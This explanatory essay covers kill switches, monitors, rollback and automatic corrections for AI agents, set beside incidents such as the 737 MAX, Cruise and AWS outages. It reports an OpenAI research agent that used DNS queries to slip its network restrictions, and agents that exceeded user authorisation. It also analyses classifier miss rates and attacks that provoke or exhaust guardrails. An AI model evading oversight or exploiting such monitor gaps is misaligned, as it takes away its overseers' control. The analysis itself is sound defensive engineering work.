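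The engines are a sensible place for the switch. Raj reports that research jobs are decentralised and change often, which OpenAI considers a poor basis for critical protections. A stop command inside the job's own code might not work if that code is what has gone wrong. The engines run on a small number of shared code paths, so OpenAI can put the check in a few places to cover every job.

Control Room also fails closed. If a technical error or an attacker takes the service down, the engines deny all requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. An attacker therefore can't free a job by disabling the switch. But an outage also halts all the research that depends on Control Room, including any job that is halfway through something like a migration. OpenAI can probably accept that for experiments. If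 the refund agent used the same design, an outage would stop every refund, and the retailer would need staff or a fallback ready to take over. OpenAI's public products are outside Control Room and have separate systems for taking models offline.

The arrangement works only if every engine performs the check. CIOL reports that OpenAI runs continuous automated checks, some by agents, for unauthorised engines that could bypass Control Room. OpenAI has not published an independent assessment of whether Control Room can still be bypassed.

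Control Room does not detect faults, stop the program around the model or reverse anything the job has done. An incident in September 2026 gives some idea of how long it can take to order a stop. A research agent in training used DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. According to CIOL, the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the query, a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, and staff stopped the run roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

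NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* adds that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have. Expecting an automatic stop may have slowed their response. Control Room could have carried out an order within 35 seconds, but staff seem to have made no clear decision for most of those two and a half hours. The agent's messages to the chatbot had also left OpenAI's network, so stopping the run later could not retrieve them.

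### A backup that can still recover

Some control engineers use runtime assurance, which means designing a fallback before they let the main system run. A simple, verified component watches a complex one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. Engineers prove that a simpler backup controller can keep the system safe and add a switch that hands over to it in time, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

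The switch has to act while the backup can still recover, which is usually before anything has visibly gone wrong. Let S be all the conditions within the safety limit, and R the part of S from which the backup can keep the system inside S from then on. In condition x, the complex controller may carry out a command u only if

next(x, u) lies in R

for every disturbance that the engineers have allowed for. Otherwise the backup takes over. If the system starts in R, every permitted command keeps it in R, so there is always a working way out, however badly the complex controller behaves.

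Suppose a driverless shuttle is approaching a wall at 10 metres per second. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the switch checks twice a second, the shuttle can travel another 5 metres before the next check, so the backup has to take over 15 metres from the wall. At 12 metres the shuttle could still stop if the backup braked immediately, but if braking started only at the next check, the shuttle would have 7 metres left and need 10. If the complex controller can also accelerate, at 2 metres per second squared, the handover distance grows to about 17.4 metres.

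One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller flies the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable.

Simplex doesn't require engineers to verify the language model behind an agent, which nobody can do, but its other requirements are hard to meet. Engineers have no equations for how a customer, a website or another company's software will respond to an agent, as they do for how a shuttle responds to its brakes. They also need an exact limit, such as "Never pay out more on an order than the customer paid." A small program can check that limit before each payment, with "make no payment" as a reliable backup. This would prevent unlimited losses, but it would not catch the refund agent paying for three items when only one came back, because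 the program can't check what is in the parcel.

The migration has something like a recovery region. As long as the old records exist, a script can return the retailer to where it started, whatever the agent has done to the copies. Deleting the old records takes the system out of that region, so the switch should come just before the deletion, even if the monitor has detected nothing suspicious.

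### Weaker models and refusals

Without a proven backup, operators use weaker substitutes. One is a less capable model that they trust more, as Carlucci and colleagues describe for a generic AI developer. Switching to it can cost much less than pausing the service. If the fallback handles 60 percent of refund requests on its own, a needless half-hour switch sends about 83 requests to staff and costs roughly $400, compared with $1,000 for a full pause. Under the formula for acting at once, switching is worthwhile if the flag has more than a 6.3 percent chance of being right, while pausing requires more than a 14.5 percent chance.

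Nobody has proved that switching to a fallback model stops the fault. A customer who persuaded the main agent to pay twice may also persuade a weaker model. The fallback also receives the conversation so far, including whatever misled the main agent, and may interpret a half-finished task less accurately. Operators can reduce these risks by removing the fallback's permission to make payments, but then the restriction provides more of the safety than the model does.

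A refusal is simpler still. At the start of a task, it usually changes nothing, and the customer can turn to a member of staff. But refusing to continue halfway through a migration has the same effect as any other stop partway through.

The software can also hand the session to the user. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's full sequence of reasoning steps and actions, and can pause a long session and alert the user. The user can review what happened and, if the flag was false, resume the work with little lost. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had earlier pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. But the user who set the task may not be an expert on the fault, and may be impatient to see the work finished.

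### Rolling back and restarting from a checkpoint

Rollback works well when the new version caused the problem. In July 2025, a faulty code change reached a cluster of OpenAI's management software that mainly handled low-priority work but also managed some live services. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model's interface and 35 minutes for search in ChatGPT. Engineers rolled back the change, and service returned to normal. The rollback didn't recover the requests that had already failed, but most users could try again.

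Automatic recovery is routine in model training. A large training run uses thousands of processors for weeks, and if one fails, all the others can halt. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, which holds the model's learned numbers and everything else needed to resume training. When a machine fails, the software replaces it, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

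Frequent saving takes time, while infrequent saving means that more work is lost in each failure. If a save takes d minutes, a restart takes r, and failures come every M minutes on average, then saving every t minutes wastes a share of the run of about

d / t + (t / 2 + r) / M

The waste is smallest when t = √(2 × d × M), an approximation that John Young published in 1974.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, 419 of them unexpected. It attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. Unexpected interruptions occurred every 3.1 hours on average, too often for an engineer to approve each restart. If saving a checkpoint took six seconds and restarting took five minutes,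 Young's formula would give a checkpoint interval of about six minutes, and the run would lose about 6 percent of its time.

Later systems have cut the losses further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes one called ByteRobust. In a three-month job on 9,600 processors, productive training took up 97 percent of the time. When ByteRobust can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines and continues training without a precise diagnosis. Most of the removed machines may be healthy, but leaving a few idle wastes much less computing time than keeping thousands waiting.

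These records are about as good as automatic correction gets, and the conditions are unusually favourable. Most faults are of known kinds, such as a dead processor or a broken connection, and the same remedy works for many of them. The software has saved the state it needs to return to. A needless restart wastes only computing time, because repeating an hour of arithmetic affects no one outside the data centre. Even under these conditions, a checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the fault began. If a processor produces wrong numbers undetected for a day, the latest checkpoints contain them too.

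The last of these conditions is less likely to hold when the model in training is an agent with tools. Reloading a checkpoint restores the model, but not a website the agent has already contacted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI isolates the work in restricted environments and virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The purpose is to contain its models, but the isolation also makes restarts safer, as long as it holds. The refund agent can't work in isolation, because its job is to move money.

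### Starting again after a pause

Ending a pause can cause damage even when the pause was right. OpenAI's status page describes an outage in which an automatic circuit breaker paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queueing changes based on information that had become outdated. When the breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

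A twenty-minute pause on the refund agent can build up the same kind of queue, with about 139 requests waiting. Some customers will have telephoned in the meantime, and staff may have paid them by hand. If the agent resumes from its saved plans, it could pay those customers again. It would be safer to discard the plans, reread every order and release the requests a few at a time. The payment service can help by accepting a unique reference for each refund and ignoring repeats, which also prevents a double payment when the agent retries after a lost confirmation.

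Gulf News recommends checking unfinished transactions and scheduled work before a restart, and agreeing beforehand on who may approve the restart. Software can do such checks for a training run without human help, by comparing the saved files with their expected contents and testing the new machine. The checks for an agent must cover other companies' systems, some of which may not show their queued work.

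### Undoing what an agent has done

Designers can make some of an agent's actions reversible from the start. A tool that moves files to a recycling folder can replace one that deletes them, and a payment service can hold each refund for an hour before sending it. The delay gives the specialist time to cancel the refund, but every honest customer also waits an hour longer.

Where an action can't be reversed, another action may make up for it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out the principle for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long task into steps T1, T2 and so on, each with a compensating step C1, C2 and so on. If the task fails after the third step, the software runs

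T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

so that it compensates for the latest step first. For a refund, T1 might record the returned item, T2 pay the customer and T3 send a confirmation. The compensation would be a correcting email, a request for the money and a reopened return. The retailer's records then look right, but the customer has had two confusing emails and may already have spent the money. Compensation can therefore fail, or succeed only on paper. It makes sense to put the hardest step to undo as late in the task as possible.

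*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has agents carry out this kind of repair themselves. AIR (Agent Incident Response) uses rules written in plain language. Each rule names the tool that activates it, describes the incident to look for and lists the repair. After every step that uses the named tool, the agent inspects its surroundings to see whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent first contains it by halting the harmful effect, then recovers by restoring a safe condition. In one example, an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed. After recovering, the agent ends the original task and writes a new rule to block similar actions in future.

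Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation and one operated a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks, wrote the response rules by hand from the benchmarks' risk categories and judged the outcomes themselves. Adding up the categories gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Incidents in repairable categories | Repaired |
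|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 | 122 |
| Simulated household | 143 | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 47 | 43 |

The repair rates are 100, 94 and 91 percent. The 100 percent is for the code agent, and it covers only 7 of the 25 risk categories. Xiao and colleagues excluded the other 18, which account for 78 percent of the code agent's incidents, because they regarded the harm as irreversible. For example, an agent can't unpublish a file that someone has already downloaded. Some of the exclusions are harder to understand, since one would expect an agent to be able to rewrite buggy code.

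A smaller problem is that the detection figures seem to include runs that should not have counted as incidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower scores in a few categories to the agent's code, which often did not contain the intended fault.

AIR did not intervene in any of 85 safe tasks, 50 in the household and 35 in the browser. This is encouraging, but with so few tasks, the true rate of wrongful interventions could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. At that rate, up to 350 of the refund agent's healthy runs would be interrupted each day. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons, which left fewer complete runs in which AIR could wrongly intervene.

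Detection and repair together took an average of about 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 38 for the browser agent. That is faster than a specialist who needs half an hour. But AIR looks for incidents only after a step is complete, when the agent may already have copied a file or ordered a payment. The checks also made safe tasks 40 to 44 percent slower.

The agent that caused the damage also repairs it, so if it misread the order when it paid, it may misread the order again when it checks. A separate repair program with its own access to the order records would be less likely to repeat the mistake. The experiments used risky tasks and rules written for those tasks, so they provide little evidence about an agent that is confused in a way nobody foresaw, and none about one that hides what it did.

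It is reasonable for an agent that has copied one file too many to end its original task after the repair. If the migration agent also ended its task after a repair, it might delete the stray copy correctly but leave 240,000 orders in one database and 160,000 in the other.

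## Actions triggered by mistake, missed or provoked

A pause, a fallback or a rollback can help only if something is wrong. The trigger relies on the monitor, which may raise false alarms or miss real faults. Someone may also set off an alarm on purpose.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 0.1 percent of the refund agent's 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful runs and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 9 / 59, or about 15 percent.

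In general, if b is the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of harmful runs the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then

precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A small f still produces many false flags because there are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one.

A precision of 15 percent is barely above the 14.5 percent needed for pausing the whole agent to be worth its cost. If only one run in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor raises 0.9 true flags a day and still about 50 false ones. Precision falls to 1.8 percent even though the monitor is no worse than before, and the pause now costs far more than it saves. A retailer that improves its agent without adjusting the trigger can reach this point without noticing.

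Even at 15 percent, pausing the whole agent on every flag would work badly, because the agent would be paused for more than half the day. With 59 flags a day, it would run for about 24 minutes on average before the next flag stopped it for half an hour. The cost rule applies to one flag at a time and leaves out the backlog that so many pauses would create.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors score each run, and the operator chooses the threshold score at which the trigger acts. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The table shows this trade-off for the refund monitor, assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful runs follow bell curves of equal width.

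| Harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs caught | False flags a day | Harmful runs missed a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 200 | 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 50 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 10 | 2.2 | 44% |
| 0.005% | 49% | 0.5 | 5.1 | 91% |

The weakest flags are much less precise than the average. Moving from the 0.1 percent to the 0.5 percent setting adds about 40 false flags a day and only 1.2 true ones, so about 3 percent of the added flags are correct. It makes more sense to pause the agent only for flags raised at the stricter setting and send the weaker ones to the specialist. Based on the earlier cost figures, this saves about $40,000 a day in needless pauses and costs about $7,000 in slower responses to real faults.

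The rollback that costs $50,000 when unnecessary requires a precision of at least 89.4 percent. Only the strictest setting in the table reaches that, and at that setting the monitor misses half of the harmful runs. This monitor therefore can't be precise enough to trigger the rollback automatically and still catch most faults.

### Measured error rates in a coding agent

Anthropic has published error rates for automatic blocking in its coding agent, Claude Code. In Claude Code's auto mode, a learned classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files in the user's project. For the rest, a quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

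The second stage works much like a higher threshold. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 percent of the actions blocked by the first stage alone would be dangerous, compared with about 17 percent of those blocked by the full system.

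Anthropic published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent, much harsher test using deliberately ambiguous instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports their figures.

| Test set | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
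| 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study | 11% | – |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | – |
| 253 actions on ambiguous instructions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

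Ji and colleagues focused on that kind of ambiguity. They gave the agent 128 scenarios based on four routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 253 resulting actions, auto mode should have blocked 142 but blocked only 27 of them. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, about the same one-fifth share, so a block gave almost no indication of whether an action was acceptable. Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because Claude Code's earlier rules had let them through. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the exact rates also depend on its judgement.

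The gap between 17 and 81 percent is probably due more to the tasks than to any change in the classifier. To use either figure, an operator has to know how often its own users give vague instructions. The refund agent's users are customers, few of whom describe a return precisely.

A wrong block in auto mode usually does little harm, which makes a precision of 17 percent easier to accept. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent would give a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 200 actions, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely. However, errors about the same misunderstood request tend to cluster.

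In the coding study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's actions, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts. But they were working on test projects and might have taken more care with their own code. The study measured only misses, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

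Auto mode blocks something in about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers. This figure includes both right and wrong blocks, so it isn't enough to show that auto mode does useful work or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks. Anthropic takes it as evidence of both.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A trigger that works as designed can still act on a fault that isn't there if its input is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moves the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure it, but the original MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

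On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off roll onwards. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control function, responded to the false reading and pushed the nose down. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later it acted again because the reading was still high.

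At low speed, two uncorrected activations could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. The pilots eventually pulled on the controls with more than 100 pounds of force, above the 75-pound regulatory limit, and could not hold their altitude. The recorder captured the 21-degree difference between the sensors, but the crew had no warning of it. Boeing's software showed the sensor-disagreement message only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

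In its safety analysis, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", the category below "hazardous", a rating that did not require a detailed study of how a single failure could cause one. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than one, because they expected pilots to correct each one in turn. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew went through 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they cut off the stabilizer's electric motor and regained control.

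Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by an erroneous sensor reading (*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022, extracted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). US investigators at the NTSB agree about MCAS but complain that the report left out their evidence on the sensor. They think an object, most likely a bird, broke off the sensor's vane.

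According to the US aviation regulator's summary of its 737 MAX review (FAA, 2020), the redesigned software compares the two sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots can no longer reset it with the trim switch. It must also stop moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

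The refund monitor can fail in the same way. If the payment service starts reporting each confirmation twice, every honest refund looks like a double payment, and even an accurate monitor would pause them all. Comparing the confirmations with the bank's record would reveal the mistake. A similar check is harder to arrange for whether a customer has manipulated the agent, because there is no second measurement to compare.

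### Voting among sensors and among monitors

When two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which one is wrong. Disabling MCAS in that case is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If the automatic function is essential, designers can add a third sensor and have the software follow the majority.

Voting is very effective when the errors are independent. Suppose the retailer uses three monitors, each as good as the original one, and acts when at least two of them flag a run. The trio catches

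3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

or 97.2 percent of the harmful runs. The same formula with 0.005 in place of 0.9 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.0075 percent, which is less than one false flag a day. Precision rises from 15 to 93 percent, enough even for the $50,000 rollback.

Most of this gain disappears if the monitors make some of their mistakes together. Precision is about 63 percent if a tenth of each monitor's errors come from causes that affect all three, and 27 percent if half do. When all three monitors misclassify a refund run for the same reason, their three votes are no stronger evidence than one, and the retailer can't tell this from the votes alone.

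Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the Lion Air investigation found a small-scale example. Boeing had treated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor and a false reading from the other as independent events, so it considered the combination practically impossible. But each sensor contains two resolvers, which turn the position of its vane into an electrical signal. KNKT found that a repair shop could give both resolvers the same error by leaving one switch on the calibration instrument in the wrong position. If the switch stayed there for the final test, the test would not reveal the error.

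Learned monitors have more in common with each other than two resolvers do. Three copies of one model with different instructions have the same training, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. In either case, all three monitors read the same transcript, so a misleading sentence from a customer reaches all of them.

Anthropic's coding study provides rough evidence that even very different reviewers do not make independent mistakes. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5 percent). If the errors were independent, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Some commands were presumably harder to recognise as dangerous, and two language models would probably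 have trouble with the same ones more often than a model and a person would.

Giving the monitors different evidence is likely to help more than adding another model. In auto mode, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate detector checks outside content before the agent receives it. For refunds, a short program could provide a useful second vote by comparing the payments on an order with the warehouse's count of returned items. A persuasive customer couldn't sway it, though it would make mistakes when the warehouse miscounts.

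### False positives that someone provokes

The error rates so far apply only when nobody is trying to cause errors. An outsider who can make a monitor raise a flag can use the safeguard to deny service to other people. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows experimentally that attackers can exploit false positives in language-model safeguards to block legitimate requests, and urges developers to test for these false positives. Most safety tests look for harmful content that gets through, so a safeguard can do well on them and still be easy to exploit in this way.

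An attacker may be able to disrupt a guardrail without causing a wrong verdict. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines attacks that make an agent's guardrail model use far more computing than normal before it decides, and they worked against a broad range of models. The paper therefore recommends that guardrails return a verdict within a predictable limit on time and computing, as well as tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A guardrail that fails closed when time runs out, as Control Room does in an outage, keeps attackers from bypassing it but lets them cause delays. Denying only the affected run and sending it to staff keeps those delays small.

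Pausing the whole refund agent on a single flag would invite this kind of attack. One message could cost the retailer about $1,000, and the attacker could send another as soon as the agent resumed. A hundred provoked flags a day would also reduce precision from 15 percent to less than 6 percent, so a threshold based on ordinary traffic would no longer be justified.

The simplest defence is to limit how much one flag can stop. If a flag pauses only one run, an attacker who provokes it mostly delays their own refund. A needless pause costs about $5, so if a justified one prevents $500 of losses, pausing is worthwhile at a precision of 1 percent. The monitor exceeds that precision even when only one run in 10,000 is harmful.

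Stronger actions should need separate evidence, preferably something customers can't create by writing messages. For example, the retailer could pause the whole agent only when refunds exceed the value of the goods that have reached the warehouse. This is safer than pausing it after ten flags in an hour. Ten flags in an hour would occur by chance about twice a year if the usual 59 flags a day were independent and spread evenly over the day, but an attacker with ten accounts could produce them deliberately.

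A daily cap on automatic pauses is risky because an attacker could use it up before starting the real theft. When the agent reaches the cap, the software should call a person or remove the agent's permission to pay, not ignore further flags. Auto mode's limit of twenty blocks works this way, since the agent can no longer act on its own after reaching it. However, anyone able to provoke enough blocks could stop an unattended job.

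### Drift and rapid switching

Ordinary changes in use, which engineers call drift, can have the same effect as an attack. After the holidays, many more customers return several items from one order. If the monitor has learned to flag a third payment on an order, its false-positive rate might double to 1 percent, and its precision would fall to about 8 percent, with no fault in the agent.

Drift can also increase misses, which are harder to notice than needless pauses because customers complain about pauses but not about an extra $200. The retailer can detect needless pauses by tracking how many flags the specialist overturns, and misses by having her check a random sample of unflagged runs. Software could instead adjust the threshold automatically to keep the number of flags steady. But if the agent slowly gets worse, the software would keep raising the threshold and leave more and more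 faults unflagged.

A reading that hovers near the threshold can trigger the same action repeatedly. Suppose the refund software switches to the fallback model at ten flags an hour and switches back when the count drops to nine. It may change models every few minutes, each time handing unfinished conversations to the other model. A thermostat avoids this problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The software could likewise switch to the fallback at ten flags an hour and return only when the count falls below four.

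Separate thresholds work only if the reading still reflects the state of the system that went wrong. Once the main agent stops handling requests, it produces no more flags, so the count falls to zero whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. The software would then restore the agent, collect ten more flags and switch again. The original MCAS had a similar weakness because it reset when the pilots released a switch, regardless of any change in the angle of attack. In the revised version that the FAA approved, MCAS can act again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack. Similarly, the refund agent could be restored only after it correctly handles a set of test orders without making real payments.

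The other standard remedy is for the software to wait and act only if the reading stays high for some time. Waiting five minutes before pausing the whole agent would cost an extra $1,000 for each real fault, or $9,000 a day with nine correctly flagged runs. If 40 of the 50 false readings return to normal in that time, the retailer avoids $40,000 in needless pauses. Five minutes would be far too long for an agent that deletes records, because the deletion may take only seconds. The software can stop such an agent immediately and delay only its restart, so that an unstable reading causes one interruption instead of several.

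## Corrective actions that cause harm themselves

An automatic response can cause harm even when the system has correctly flagged a problem. In a robotaxi accident in 2023, the loss of a Mars orbiter in 2006 and a cloud outage in 2025, an automatic response made a real problem worse. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, MCAS reacted when no stall was developing.

### A robotaxi that moved off again

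On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company in which General Motors held a majority. It braked but still ran over her. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a reconstruction by the engineering consultants Exponent:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
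|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registered a collision |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on factors such as what the car had hit and on which side. The software located the impact using its tracking of nearby objects from just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying low on the road, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and classified a frontal impact as a side impact.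 It therefore chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop.

In STPA's terms, the pull-over was a command given when harmful. Cruise's design depended on the software knowing where the impact had been, and the software had no good way to tell when it was wrong. With an uncertain diagnosis, it is safer to compare what each response would do if the diagnosis were mistaken. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car, H the harm of driving on if so, and B the harm of blocking a lane if not. Pulling over is better only when

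p < B / (B + H)

If driving on could do a thousand times as much harm as blocking the lane, it is justified only when the probability of that harm is below about 0.1 percent. A position estimated from one raised leg isn't reliable enough to establish that.

Better evidence was available from a side camera, which had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not track them. But the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, which left little time for a second check. A person could hardly have helped either. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote operator saw that the car was already pulling over. A safeguard that checks for malfunctions in the car, not for people, finally stopped it.

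NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says 950 vehicles had the recalled software. Cruise said its updated version would have kept the car stationary in this accident. That is a fairly weak test of the update, because software that never moved after a collision would also pass, and it would sometimes leave passengers in fast traffic.

### A protective response that overheated a battery

Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years, longer than any other spacecraft sent to Mars, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007). In 2006, controllers sent a routine command to the wrong memory address and corrupted some of the spacecraft's positioning parameters. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) traces the loss of the spacecraft five months later to this error.

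On 2 November, controllers ordered Mars Global Surveyor to make a routine adjustment to its solar panels. The spacecraft sent a series of alarms and reported that it had stabilised, and then contact was lost. NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* describes what probably followed. The spacecraft turned to an angle that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, which eventually drained both. The antenna was pointing the wrong way, so the spacecraft couldn't report its condition. A fuller copy of the release, *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Global Surveyor Loss*, adds that the spacecraft had probably lost the power to control its orientation within 11 hours.

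NASA's review board found that the programmed safety response did not check whether the orientation would keep the spacecraft at a safe temperature. The supposedly safe state lasted less than half a day, and the spacecraft had no way to alert its operators. The board recommended that other missions check their contingency modes for overheating. Designers should also check for anything else that could run out or fail while a system waits, including its link to its operators. These checks should be repeated during the wait, because the spacecraft reported that it was stable before it made the harmful turn.

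The refund agent's pause could fail in a similar way if the alert to the specialist used the same messaging service as the agent. A fault in that service could then trigger the pause and block the alert, leaving customers waiting without the specialist knowing. A separate timer could alert her whenever the refund system's regular status message didn't arrive.

### Automated systems that undid each other's work

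AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business. Many of its services depend on DynamoDB, a database service that other software finds through DNS records. Automation keeps these records up to date as servers fail and new ones start. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a program called the Planner writes new plans for the records. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the loss of one copy doesn't stop the updates. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

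1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor applied its plan, by now badly out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that plan because of its age, although it was now in use.

Deleting the plan removed every network address for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m. The design assumed that the result of a check made at the start would still hold at the end. The Enactor should have repeated the check immediately before each change, and the clean-up should have confirmed that a plan was out of use before deleting it.

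Other automatic corrections then caused new problems. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, use health checks to remove broken ones. That morning, new servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing its checks. Repeatedly removing and restoring this equipment overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors it had caused stopped.

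Automation in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but AWS couldn't start new machines at the time. This left the affected clusters partway through a change and unable to answer queries. AWS finished restoring them almost 26 hours after it repaired the DNS records. Securing the replacement before taking the old machine out of use would have been safer.

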